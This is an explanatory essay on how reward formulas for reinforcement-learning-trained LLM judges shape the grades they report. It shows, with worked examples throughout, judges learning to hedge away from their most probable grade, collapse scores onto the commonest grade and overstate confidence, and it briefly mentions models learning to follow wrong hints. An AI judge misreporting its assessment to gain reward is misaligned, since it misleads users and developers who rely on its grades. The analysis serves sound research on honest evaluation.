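# Which reward functions make a trained judge report its honest ordinal assessment

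## What a graded judge reports and what honest reporting means

A language model can act as a judge that reads an item, such as a student's essay or another model's answer, writes out some reasoning, and grades the item, often with a whole number from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Such a scale is ordinal, meaning that the grades have an order but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. Developers can train a judge by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a formula assigns each output a reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. For a judge, the formula compares its grade with a reference label, which is the grade that people or another model gave the same item.

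If the evidence leaves no doubt about the label, the same grade has the highest expected reward under almost any sensible formula. But when the judge is unsure, two rewards that both look like plain measures of accuracy can differ on which grade that is, and neither grade is necessarily the one users think they are getting.

Model judges now widely stand in for human annotators because human grading is expensive and hard to scale, according to *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026). Their verdicts are also used in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes work that converts these verdicts into rewards for models learning to answer medical and scientific questions, so those models can learn the judge's errors.

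Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) trained judges of this kind in *MENLO*. Annotators graded the native-like quality of chatbot replies in 47 language varieties on a scale of 1 to 5. The judge saw two replies to the same prompt, reasoned about them and graded each. A grade equal to the annotators' label received a reward of 1, and a grade one step away received 0.5. The reward also included terms for ranking the two replies correctly and keeping to the output format. The team then used one trained judge to provide the reward for training a chatbot. Human raters in ten languages found that the chatbot improved by 0.36 points on the five-point scale, while the grades of a second judge, also trained by reinforcement learning, showed a gain of 0.86.

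### Belief, report and reward

A judge's *belief* about an item is the set of probabilities that its evidence supports for each possible reference label, where p(y) is the probability that the label is y. The term doesn't imply any inner conviction. A judge can be uncertain about a label even though somebody has already written it down. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about question answering, where a model's answer is either right or wrong, but a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain which. One way to interpret p(1) is as the share of items with the label 1 among all the items that look the same to the judge as this one.

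The belief concerns the label, which need not match the item's true quality. If the annotators were lenient, a well-informed judge expects lenient labels.

The *report*, written a, is what the judge outputs. For now it is a single grade, though a judge can also attach a confidence to its grade or state a probability for every grade. The reward r(a, y) is what the report a earns when the label turns out to be y. Since the judge does not see y, the quantity that matters is the *expected reward*, which weights each possible payoff by its probability:

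R(a) = Σ p(y) r(a, y), summed over all labels y.

The *best response* is the report with the highest R(a).

Suppose the item is a chatbot's answer to a medical question. The answer reads well, but it recommends a dose that looks too high. If the dose is dangerous, the annotators will have given a 1; if it is merely unusual, a 2 or a 3. The judge's evidence supports this belief:

| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
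|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is the label | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Probability of this grade or lower | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

Under an exact-match reward, which is 1 if the report equals the label and 0 otherwise, the expected reward for reporting a grade is the probability the judge assigns to that grade. Reporting 1 has an expected reward of 0.45 and reporting 2 has 0.30, so the best response is 1. Under some other rewards, the best response to the same belief is 2.

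### Why training moves a judge toward the best response

The *MENLO* judges learned through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. For each item, GRPO samples a group of outputs from the current model and scores each one. It then calculates each output's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the output's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely, so it depends on how each output scored relative to the others in its group, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If every output in the group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and training reinforces none of the outputs.

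Suppose a judge is trained with an exact-match reward on many items like the doubtful medical answer, and for each item it samples eight outputs, of which five report 1 and three report 2. On the 45% of items whose label is 1, each report of 1 has an advantage of about +0.77 and each report of 2 about −1.29. On the 30% whose label is 2, the signs reverse. On the remaining 25%, both grades are wrong, so all eight rewards are zero and there is no update. Averaged over all items, the advantage is about +0.12 for a report of 1 and −0.19 for a report of 2, so the judge drifts toward reporting 1. The probabilities affect training only through how often each label occurs, and no step computes an expected reward.

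This is why the best response is a useful prediction even for a judge that doesn't want to score well. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and that a trained agent need not represent or want reward, much as evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness. Readers have disputed Turner's larger conclusion, that reward will not be the main goal of capable trained agents, and *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) offers a way to detect models that do aim at whatever they think the grader rewards. The argument about judges depends only on the narrower point, since selection is enough even if the judge doesn't intend to score well, and intent would at most speed it up.

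*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this sort of selection with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads from one generation to the next. For any property that can be read off an output, such as "reports a 2", the change in its average level over one training step equals the covariance between the property and the factor by which the step multiplied each output's probability.

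Their experiment shows how strong this effect can be. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint that another person had suggested a certain answer. They rewarded only correct answers, not agreement with the hint. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the models followed almost every wrong hint in the test. Following hints that reliable is plausibly the best response for a model that finds the sums hard, and the models learned to do so without anyone asking them to defer.

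Training pushes the judge towards the best response, but the judge may not reach it. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the weight that a behaviour gains per batch under GRPO is proportional to the fraction of sampled outputs that show the behaviour multiplied by their average advantage. A grade that the judge never samples therefore gains no weight, however high its reward would have been.

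### An honest grade needs a directive

An honest judge could report the mode, the median or the mean of its belief about the doubtful medical answer, since each summarizes that belief truthfully. The mode, or most probable grade, is 1. The median is 2, the lowest grade at which the cumulative probability in the table reaches one half. The mean is 0.45 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.20 × 3 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.85.

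Forecasters faced this problem long before models were trained as judges. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2010) quotes a complaint by the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams that people ask forecasters for their "best prediction" without saying what "best" means. Some forecasters therefore give a mean, some a median and some a mode, while users often assume that all of them gave means. Murphy and Daan had proposed a remedy in 1985, which was to give forecasters a *directive*, an instruction that specifies which summary of their belief to report.

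Gneiting's simulation shows what happens without one. Several forecasters predict a volatile asset price 100,000 times. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the prices and always reports the true mean. A "pessimist" knows nothing and always reports 0.05. The pessimist has the lower average absolute error, 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, because reporting the median minimizes expected absolute error, and the prices are so skewed that their median lies well below their mean. Another forecaster, "Mr. Bayes", knows what the statistician knows and also learns the scoring formula in advance, so he reports the median and gets an error of 0.86.

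Gneiting concludes that there are two sound ways to ask forecasters for a single number. One is to tell them the scoring formula beforehand and let them optimise for it. The other is to name the summary wanted and score it with a *consistent* formula, meaning that no other report ever has a better expected score than that summary.

Reinforcement learning trains a judge to give the grades that earn the most reward on average, whether or not its developers intended this. The prompt may ask for the most probable grade, but if the reward favours the median, repeated updates will push the judge toward the median. A grading rubric does not resolve this if it describes what a 1 or a 3 looks like but not which grade to give when the evidence points to both. To get honest grades, developers have to decide which summary of the judge's beliefs they want and then choose a reward that is consistent with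 it.

There is no single right choice of directive. The mode suits a user who needs the exact category as often as possible. The median depends only on the order of the grades, so any relabelling that keeps the order leaves the median grade unchanged. The mean also depends on the spacing between grades. If grade 4 stood for a quality of 10, the mean of the belief above would rise from 1.85 to 2.15, while the median would stay at grade 2. This is a real objection to the mean on a scale without equal spacing. A judge that may only answer in whole numbers also cannot report a mean such as 1.85.

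### Hedging, score collapse and misreported uncertainty

A directive makes it possible to say what went wrong when a trained judge misleads its users. Three failures are easy to confuse but have different causes.

*Hedging* means reporting something other than what the directive specifies because that report has a higher expected reward. Suppose the directive specifies the mode and the reward gives some credit for near misses. A report of 2 then gets partial credit when the label is 1 or 3, so it can have a higher expected reward than the honest report of 1. A single grade can't show whether the judge hedged, because a 2 could also be an honest median, or the honest mode of a judge with different evidence. A test for hedging therefore has to measure the judge's belief separately or use items constructed so that the right belief is known.

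*Score collapse* is visible only across many items, when the judge gives most of them the same grade or one of a few grades, whatever their labels. An honest judge can produce it, since a judge with very weak evidence may truthfully find the same grade most probable every time. It can also occur without training. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports tests in which prompted judges graded pairs of responses, one known to be preferred over the other. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 70B gave the preferred response the higher grade in only 50.1% of pairs and InternLM2.5 20B in 16.9%, largely because ties were common. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), model judges scored 977 essays from Brazil's ENEM examination on a scale from 0 to 1000. On average they scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Since judges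 compress the scale even before they are rewarded for grading, attributing collapse to a reward requires comparing the trained judge with the same judge before training.

Collapse is especially harmful when the judge's grades serve as rewards for another model. GRPO learns from differences within a group, and *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that a judge score that is constant within a group adds no information about which output was better. Zhang and colleagues saw the benefit of finer distinctions when they replaced true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. Tied rewards became rarer in all eight of their settings, and the models trained on the ratings scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, although the ratings were not consistently more accurate judgments. The harm is more direct in clinical scoring, where *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that poorly calibrated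 grades are a patient safety issue.

*Misreported uncertainty* can occur even when the grade is correct. If a judge reports "1, and I am 95% sure" about the medical answer when its evidence supports only 45%, it has given the correct mode but a false confidence. Forecasters address this with a *proper scoring rule*, a reward whose expected value is highest when the stated probabilities match the judge's beliefs. A reward for correctness alone doesn't encourage honest probabilities, because it gives a lucky guess the same reward as a well-founded answer. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with that reward on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. But its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and was off by 0.37 on average, as one would expect from a model that always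 claims to be certain and is wrong 37% of the time.

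## What exact-match and partial-credit rewards pay for

A developer who wants a judge's most probable grade can use the exact-match reward, since reporting that grade always maximizes the judge's expected reward. But when the label is 1, a judge gets no reward for either a 2 or a 5, although the 2 is much closer. Many developers of trained judges have therefore added credit for near misses. The form of that credit affects which grade an unsure judge learns to report.

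### Six reward formulas

Whitehouse and colleagues gave half credit for a grade one step from the label. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *FairJudge*, use the same scheme with different numbers, giving 2 points for an exact match, 1 for a miss by one grade and 0 for a larger miss. They use this reward when they train their judge to give the same score with and without written reasoning. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, train a judge to score two answers to the same question, each from 1 to 10, using GPT-4's scores as the reference.

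Other judges predict an average of many people's ratings, which need not be a whole number. *Q-Insight* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rates the quality of images and treats each predicted rating as simply right or wrong, to avoid very large or very small rewards. *ReviewRL* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to review scientific papers and compares its rating with the average of the human reviewers' ratings. *Ranking-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Ordinal Ranking* (Hao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to estimate people's ages, count objects and rate the beauty of photographs.

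In the table, d is the distance between the reported grade and the label.

| Developers | What the model grades | Reward for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Whitehouse and colleagues | Chatbot replies, 1–5 | 1 if d = 0; 0.5 if d = 1; otherwise 0 |
| Yang and colleagues | Answers to instructions, whole-number scores | 2 − d, but never less than 0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Pairs of answers, 1–10 each | 1.0 if both scores are exact; 0.6 if their order is right and the two errors add up to at most 2; otherwise 0 |
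| Li and colleagues | Images, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 1 if d < 0.35; otherwise 0 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Scientific papers, 1–10 | exp(−d²/2σ²), a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve |
| Hao and colleagues | Ages, object counts, photographs | (1 − d/2δ)² if d ≤ δ; otherwise 0 |

The developer chooses the widths σ and δ, and larger values make the credit fall more slowly with distance. The formulas are usually one part of the total reward. All six teams also reward or require a readable output format, and Zeng and colleagues give equal weight to a second model's score for the written review. Such terms don't change which grade is best as long as they don't depend on the grade, but terms that compare two grades do change it, as shown below.

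The first two formulas in the table are equivalent, since 2, 1, 0 is twice 1, 0.5, 0. Gneiting notes that multiplying a score by a positive constant never changes the best report, and neither does adding an amount that depends only on the outcome. The doubling doesn't affect the updates in GRPO either, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

### Credit for distance smooths the belief

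Suppose that the reward depends only on distance, and write g(d) for the credit at distance d. The expected reward of grade a is then

R(a) = g(0) p(a) + g(1) [p(a−1) + p(a+1)] + g(2) [p(a−2) + p(a+2)] + …,

where the probability of any grade off the scale is zero. This is a weighted sum of the probability of grade a and the probabilities of the grades around it. Calculating it for every grade produces a smoothed copy of the belief, much as a moving average smooths a jagged line on a chart. The best response is the peak of the smoothed copy, which may be somewhere other than the peak of the belief itself.

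The shape of g determines how much it smooths the belief. With an exact-match reward, g is zero everywhere except at d = 0, so the belief is unchanged and the best response is its mode. A narrow g moves the best response away from the mode only when two grades are almost equally probable. With a wide g, probability from across the scale contributes to every grade's expected reward, and the best response becomes a kind of centre of the belief. If g is a wide Gaussian, this centre is close to the mean.

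The choice of reward matters when the judge's belief is lopsided or has more than one peak. If the belief is symmetric around a single peak, its mean, median and mode coincide, and Gneiting cites a 1969 theorem by Granger showing that their common value is the best report under a broad class of symmetric scores. For example, a judge that thinks a reply is probably a 3, and equally likely to be a 2 or a 4, will report 3 under every formula in the table that suits a single whole-number grade.

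### Half credit can move the judge off its mode

If a grade one step from the label earns a credit of w and anything further away earns nothing, the expected reward is

R(a) = p(a) + w [p(a−1) + p(a+1)].

In the previous section's example of the medical answer with the doubtful dose, the judge's belief is lopsided. With w = 0.5, the expected rewards are as follows.

| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
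| Exact-match reward | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Half credit for one grade off | 0.60 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0.15 | 0.025 |

The best response moves from 1 to 2 because a 2 gets half credit if the label is 1 or 3, whereas a 1 gets half credit only if the label is 2.

The difference of 0.025 is small, but it reverses the direction of training. In the earlier group of eight outputs, where five report 1 and three report 2, the average advantage under the exact-match reward was positive for reports of 1. With half credit, a report of 2 also scores higher than a report of 1 when the label is 3, so 2 is the better report on 50% of these items and 1 on 45%. The average advantage becomes about +0.06 for a report of 2 and −0.04 for a report of 1, so the judge drifts toward 2.

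Answering 2 is hedging if the judge was told to report the mode, but it is the honest answer if the judge was told to report the median. In that second case, the exact-match reward would have trained the judge to give a different answer.

A judge that is confident enough avoids this problem. If w is at most 0.5 and one grade has more than half of the probability, reporting that grade is always the best response. Moving to a neighbouring grade loses (1 − w) times the difference between their probabilities and gains at most w times the probability of the next grade along. The loss is larger because 1 − w is at least w, and a grade with a majority leads its neighbour by more than the probability of that next grade. If w is above 0.5, the guarantee holds only when the grade's probability exceeds w. With a credit of 0.8 for near misses, a judge that is 75% sure of a grade can do better by reporting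 another.

Half credit therefore distorts reports only on items where no grade has a majority, and those are the items where users have the most reason to care what the grade means.

### The cut-off can lose the median too

Half credit led to the median in the medical example, but it does not always do so. Its values of 1, 0.5 and 0 follow the straight line 1 − d/2. If the reward continued along that line, with −0.5 for a miss by three grades and −1 for a miss by four, the best response would be the median for any belief. The reward instead stops falling at a distance of two, so a miss by four earns the same reward as a miss by two.

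Suppose a chatbot's answer relies on a study that the judge cannot identify. If the chatbot invented the study, the annotators probably gave the answer a 1. If the study is real, the answer is very good, and they probably gave it a 4 or a 5. The judge's belief is (0.32, 0.10, 0.10, 0.22, 0.26), which has a mode of 1, a median of 3 and a mean of 3.00.

| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
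| Probability that it is the label | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Expected reward with half credit | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Expected reward without the cut-off | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

With half credit, the best response is 4. This is not the mode, the median or the mean, so the report would be dishonest under any of the three directives. A user who sees the 4 might reasonably conclude that the judge thinks the answer is good, even though the judge's evidence gives a 32% chance that the answer deserves the lowest grade.

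The last row shows that the cut-off is responsible. The expected reward for grade 3 is 0.26 in both rows, since no label on a five-point scale is more than two steps from 3. The expected reward for grade 4 rises from 0.24 to 0.40, because the cut-off removes the 0.5 penalty for reporting 4 when the label is 1, which has a probability of 0.32. With the cut-off, the judge therefore expects a higher reward for reporting 4 than for reporting 3.

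The cut-off makes no difference when the judge's belief covers at most three adjacent grades. No plausible label is then more than two steps from a plausible report, and the best response is always the median. Well-made labels don't guarantee such a narrow belief, because the judge may be unsure even when annotators agree closely. Whitehouse and colleagues had at least three annotators rate each reply, and measured their agreement at 0.84 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Even with agreement that close, a judge with poor Bengali may consider every grade possible for a Bengali reply that native speakers all recognize sounds wrong.

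### Grades 1 and 5 need more evidence

Partial credit has a particular effect at the ends of the scale. Grade 1 has a neighbour only above it, so its expected reward is p(1) + w p(2), while that of grade 2 is p(2) + w [p(1) + p(3)]. Subtracting one from the other shows that grade 1 is at least as good as grade 2 only if

(1 − w) [p(1) − p(2)] ≥ w p(3).

For reporting grade 1 to have at least as high an expected reward as reporting grade 2, grade 1 must be at least as probable as grade 2 if there is no partial credit, and at least as probable as grades 2 and 3 together if near misses get half credit. In the medical example, 0.45 is less than 0.30 + 0.20, so reporting grade 2 has the higher expected reward under half credit. Grade 1 would still be the best response if the credit for near misses were below 3/7, or about 0.43. By symmetry, the same condition applies to grade 5, with grades 4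 and 3 in place of grades 2 and 3.

If a judge thinks a middle grade such as 3 is the most likely label, the probability it puts on lower grades can balance the probability it puts on higher ones. A judge that favours grade 1 can only be wrong in one direction, so all its doubt pulls the report inward. Granger's theorem doesn't prevent this at the ends of the scale, because a belief that peaks at grade 1 can be symmetric only if the judge is certain.

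The effect is strongest when a near miss earns full credit (w = 1). The left side of the condition is then zero, so reporting grade 1 can never be better than reporting grade 2, and it is equally good only if p(3) is zero. A judge that is certain the label is 1 has no reason to report 1, since a 2 earns the same reward. A judge that puts any probability on grade 3 does best by reporting only 2, 3 or 4, so the five-point scale is reduced to three points.

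Suppose a clinic withholds every chatbot answer with a grade of 1, and that 100 answers look to the judge exactly like the one with the doubtful dose. Annotators would have given about 45 of them a 1. A judge that maximizes the exact-match reward gives all 100 a grade of 1, so the clinic withholds every dangerous answer along with about 55 others. With half credit, the judge gives all 100 a grade of 2, and the clinic withholds none. The judge's average error falls from 0.85 grades to 0.75, so a developer who monitors only that figure would see an improvement.

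### Tolerance rewards ask for the modal interval

When a reward gives full credit to any report within a fixed distance c of the outcome, the best response is to report the midpoint of the interval of length 2c that contains the most probability. Statisticians call this interval the *modal interval*. Gneiting states the best response for a score that counts a forecast as wrong if it misses by more than c.

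Li and colleagues' reward has a tolerance of 0.35, so each report covers a window 0.7 wide on the scale from 1 to 5. Suppose a photograph has an unusual blur, and the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that people disliked it and gave it an average rating between 1.9 and 2.1. Otherwise, it thinks the average is equally likely to be anywhere from 3 to 5. A window around 2 has a 40% chance of containing the average, while a window within the upper range has only a 21% chance. The judge therefore does best by reporting a rating between about 1.75 and 2.25, even though it thinks the average is probably above 3 and its mean estimate is 3.2.

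If the developer widened the tolerance to 1, the best window would run from 1.9 to 3.9. It would cover the lower range and nearly half of the upper one, for a total probability of 0.67. The best response would then be 2.9, almost a whole point higher than before on the same evidence. That rating would fall in the gap between the two ranges, where the judge assigns no probability to the true average.

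A developer could see the tolerance reward as an approximate way of asking for the mode. Some approximation is unavoidable for continuous ratings. Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, discuss a proof by Heinrich that no reward is strictly consistent with the mode of a continuous quantity across the usual broad classes of beliefs. They also prove that one can't get around this by eliciting a finite number of other summaries, such as means of various kinds, and calculating the mode from those, as long as the summaries meet a mild technical condition that most familiar ones satisfy. Whole-number grades don't have this problem, because the mode is the most probable grade and the exact-match reward is consistent with it.

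A developer may reasonably want to know the modal interval, the range of a given width that is most likely to contain the label. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) shows that the tolerance reward is essentially the only consistent score for this interval, up to a positive multiple and an added term that depends only on the outcome. A developer who wants the modal interval should therefore use the tolerance reward and tell users to read the grade as the centre of that range.

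Brehmer and Gneiting also require both ends of the interval to be possible outcomes. With whole grades from 1 to 5 and a tolerance of one, the only such intervals are 1–3, 2–4 and 3–5, whose midpoints are 2, 3 and 4. If each grade is read as the midpoint of an interval, so that a 2 means "somewhere from 1 to 3", the absence of grades 1 and 5 is no longer a fault, because none of these intervals is centred on 1 or 5.

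The effect of the tolerance depends on the spacing of the labels. If both the labels and the reports were whole numbers, any tolerance below 1, including 0.35, would be the same as an exact match. A developer who takes this formula from image ratings and applies it to five whole-number grades will train the judge to report the mode.

### Wide rewards lead to a mean or a median

The Gaussian reward that Zeng and colleagues use has no sharp cut-off, and increasing its width σ moves the best response from the mode toward the mean. The table compares it with the simpler rewards for a judge that can report only whole grades.

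| Reward | Best grade for the doubtful dose | Best grade for the untraceable study |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 1 |
| Half credit for one grade off | 2 | 4 |
| Full credit for one grade off | 2 | 4 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Gaussian, σ = 2 | 2 | 3 |

For the untraceable study, the best response moves from 1 to 4 and then to 3 as the Gaussian widens. At σ = 0.5, there is too little smoothing to combine grades 4 and 5, so grade 1 has the highest peak. At σ = 1, grades 4 and 5 merge into a peak higher than the one at grade 1. At σ = 2, the two sides of the belief merge and the peak is in the middle. A developer who adjusts σ to make training smoother therefore also changes which summary of the judge's belief the reward favors.

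If the judge could report decimals, its best rating for the doubtful dose would be about 1.13 at σ = 0.5, 1.59 at σ = 1 and 1.78 at σ = 2. The best rating approaches the mean of 1.85 as σ grows because the Gaussian is almost equal to 1 − d²/(2σ²) when the errors are small compared with σ. Maximizing its expected value is then nearly the same as minimizing the expected squared error, which the mean does.

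Hao and colleagues describe their reward as inspired by squared error, but its best response approaches the median when δ is large, whereas the Gaussian's approaches the mean. Multiplying out the square in their formula gives 1 − d/δ + d²/4δ². When δ is large, the second term is much bigger than the third, so the reward falls almost in proportion to the error. The Gaussian behaves differently because it is flat near an error of zero, so a small miss barely lowers the reward, while Hao and colleagues' reward falls fastest there.

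The median has the higher expected reward only when the tolerance is very wide. At δ = 4, every label on a five-point scale earns some credit, yet for the untraceable study, grade 4 still has a higher expected reward than the median of 3, by 0.677 to 0.671. This is because the third term makes each further step away from the label reduce the credit by less than the step before. At δ = 10, the median is ahead by 0.859 to 0.857. With narrower tolerances, the credit also drops from 0.25 to zero at the edge, which gives the judge a reason to keep as many plausible labels as possible just inside the limit, as a tolerance reward does.

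### Grading two replies at once

The rewards so far score each grade separately. Whitehouse and colleagues also add 1 point if the judge's two grades put the replies in the right order, where a tie counts as right only if the labels are tied. With this bonus, the grade that earns the most reward for one reply can depend on the other reply.

Suppose the judge sees the doubtful medical answer next to another answer whose label it is certain is 2. Grading the doubtful answer 2 would declare a tie, which has probability 0.30, while grading it 1 would declare it worse, which has probability 0.45. The total expected reward is 1.925 if the judge grades both answers 2, and 2.05 if it grades the doubtful one 1 and the other 2. The bonus more than offsets the 0.025 that the judge loses by reporting its mode.

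Now suppose that the other answer certainly has a label of 1. Grading both answers 1 has an expected reward of 2.05, while raising the doubtful answer's grade to 2 has an expected reward of 2.175, because there is a 55% chance that it is the better of the two. The judge therefore does best by giving the same answer, on the same evidence, a 1 in the first pair and a 2 in the second. The bonus is a sensible reward for ranking, but it makes the grade depend on the other answer in the pair, so the grade is not a fixed summary of the judge's belief about one answer.

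Order matters even more in the reward that Chen and colleagues use. The judge gains 2.0 points for a correct order and loses 1.5 for a wrong one. If it assigns probability P to the order it reports, this part of the reward has an expected value of 3.5P − 1.5. Like an exact-match reward, this is highest when the judge reports the most probable of the three possible orders: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they are tied. The rest of the content reward, including a small bonus for confidence, is worth at most 1.2 points. So if one order is at least 35 percentage points more probable than each of the others, reporting it outweighs anything the judge could gain by adjusting its scores.

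Once the judge has chosen an order, the reward only loosely constrains its scores. The judge gets 0.6 whenever the order is right and the two errors add up to at most 2, and an exact match adds only 0.4. A report of 7 and 4 earns at least 0.6 for 13 pairs of labels. A report of 6 and 5 does so for only 8, because 5 of the pairs within the same distance are ties or have the opposite order. If the judge has little idea which of these pairs is correct, the condition on order can therefore reward it for exaggerating the gap between the answers, whereas smoothing a single belief pulls grades toward each other.

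### What can be said for partial credit

The best argument for partial credit is that a near miss shows more understanding than a large error. When the label is 1, an exact-match reward scores a report of 2 the same as a report of 5. In the GRPO group with five reports of 1 and three reports of 2, the exact-match reward provided no update on the 25% of items labeled 3 or 4. With half credit, a report of 2 gets a higher reward than a report of 1 when the label is 3, so only the 5% of items labeled 4 provide no update.

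This advantage comes from using distance and doesn't require a cut-off. A reward that kept falling linearly with distance would also separate the reports when the label is 4, and the judge's best response would be the median for every belief. Extra updates also help only if they move the judge toward the desired report. When the directive is to report the mode, the updates from labels of 3 push the judge away from it.

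When labels are noisy, partial credit softens the penalty for disagreeing with them, but it doesn't recover the grade that a careful annotator would have given. If one annotator gives a 2 where most would have given a 1, a judge that gives a 1 loses less under partial credit than under exact match, which seems fairer. But the noise has already spread the judge's belief about the label over neighbouring grades, and partial credit smooths that belief a second time. Recovering the careful annotator's grade would require undoing the first smoothing, for example by collecting more ratings per item or by modelling how annotators err.

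A better version of this argument is that when each grade has few labels, counting neighbouring labels together gives a steadier signal, though it adds some bias. Studies of the modal interval offer only limited support for this. In a simulation that Dearborn and Frongillo discuss, Heinrich drew samples from a two-peaked distribution and tried to find the higher peak using windows of different widths. At every width, the midpoint of the best window was closer to the higher peak in at most 438 of 1,000 trials, and the success rate fell when the window extended less than 0.1 to either side. Pooling labels is also less necessary on a five-point scale, since thousands of labels fall on just five values.

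Partial credit is justified when it reflects how much harm errors do. Gneiting gives an example from medicine, where Henderson and colleagues proposed counting a forecast of a patient's remaining lifetime as accurate if the true figure lies between half and twice the forecast. They argued that most people would accept a forecast of two months if the patient died after one to four. If a one-grade error harms the people who use a judge's grades half as much as any larger error, then 2 is the right grade for the doubtful dose and 4 is the right grade for the untraceable study. This is Gneiting's option of letting the forecaster optimize for a known formula. The developer must then tell users that the grade has the highest expected credit under that formula, and that it may not be the judge's most probable grade, its median or its mean.

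## How weak evidence and noisy labels pull scores toward the commonest grade

The examples so far took the judge's belief as given, but in training that belief depends on how common each label is (the *base rates*), what the judge can tell about the item, and how people or models produced the labels. When the judge can tell little about the item, its belief mostly reflects the base rates, and its best response may be to give almost every item the most common grade.

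### A judge with weak evidence relies on base rates

Suppose 5% of the labels in a training set are 1, 10% are 2, 20% are 3, 40% are 4 and 25% are 5. These figures are invented, but their mean of 3.70 and standard deviation of 1.10 are close to the 3.80 and 1.20 that Whitehouse and colleagues report for their annotators' grades. Under an exact-match reward, a judge that learned nothing from reading the items would still learn to report 4, because 4 matches the label on 40% of items and no other grade matches on more than 25%.

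Most judges learn something from the items. Let L be the share of items on which the judge's evidence indicates the true label. On the remaining items the evidence indicates a random grade, with the same base rates, and the judge cannot tell the two kinds of item apart. If b(y) is the base rate of label y and the evidence indicates grade k, the judge's belief is

p(k) = (1 − L) b(k) + L, and p(y) = (1 − L) b(y) for every other grade y.

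When the evidence indicates a 2, the probability of a 2 is 0.10(1 − L) + L and the probability of a 4 is 0.40(1 − L). A 2 is more likely than a 4 only when L is above 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. Below that point, a judge with an exact-match reward does best by reporting 4 despite the evidence.

When a grade one step off earns half credit, the judge reports 4 until L passes 0.26. Between 0.26 and 0.31 it reports 3, even though neither the evidence nor the base rates favour that grade, because 3 is one step from both 2 and 4 and so earns half credit for either. Above 0.31 it reports 2. The table gives, for each indicated grade, the values of L at which the judge stops reporting 4.

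| Grade the evidence indicates | Exact-match reward | Half credit for one grade off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reports 1 above 0.26 | Reports 1 above 0.34 |
| 2 | Reports 2 above 0.23 | Reports 3 above 0.26, and 2 above 0.31 |
| 3 | Reports 3 above 0.17 | Reports 3 above 0.26 |
| 4 | Always reports 4 | Always reports 4 |
| 5 | Reports 5 above 0.13 | Reports 5 above 0.26 |

When the evidence indicates a 5, half credit doubles the threshold for reporting it. If the evidence is right, a report of 4 still earns half the reward, so the judge gains less by reporting 5 but gives up the same advantage of reporting the most common grade.

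### Honest collapse and hedged collapse

If L is below 0.13, the judge reports 4 for every item under either reward. This is score collapse, but a judge told to report the mode is being honest, since 4 is the most probable label for each item. Changing the reward can't prevent this collapse as long as the mode remains the best response, so the judge needs better evidence.

When L is between 0.13 and 0.26, the two rewards lead to different results. At L = 0.25, a judge with the exact-match reward follows its evidence unless that evidence indicates a 1. It gives 45% of items a 4 and matches the label on 45.7% of all items. With half credit, the same judge on the same evidence gives every item a 4 and matches the label on 40%. Giving every item a 4 is hedging, because the judge does so even when the evidence indicates a 5, which is then the most probable label. The judge isn't reporting its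 honest median either, which would be 3 whenever the evidence indicated a 1, 2 or 3.

The base rates come from the training labels, so they can be out of date by the time a developer uses the judge. If a new chatbot is worse and most of its replies deserve a 2, a judge with weak evidence will keep giving them 4s.

Judges that have only been prompted may not have learned the base rates. Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, had three models rate 1,500 machine learning papers from 1 to 10 and compared the ratings with the human reviewers' averages. Without reviewing guidelines, the models' root mean squared errors ranged from 3.06 to 3.86 points, which is probably much worse than a constant guess. In *GUIDE* (2025), which tests models that advise on research ideas, human ratings had a variance of 1.46, so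 always guessing their mean would have given a root mean squared error of only about 1.2. Adding the NeurIPS reviewing guidelines reduced the three models' errors to between 2.07 and 2.72, so a trained judge could still improve a lot by learning just the base rates.

A low average error can therefore be weak evidence that a judge reads well. *Beyond Rating* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written reviews, notes that human scores often cluster around values such as 5 or 6 and that models can fit this pattern superficially. The small model Qwen3-8B had a lower average error than GPT-5.2, though its reviews had less depth.

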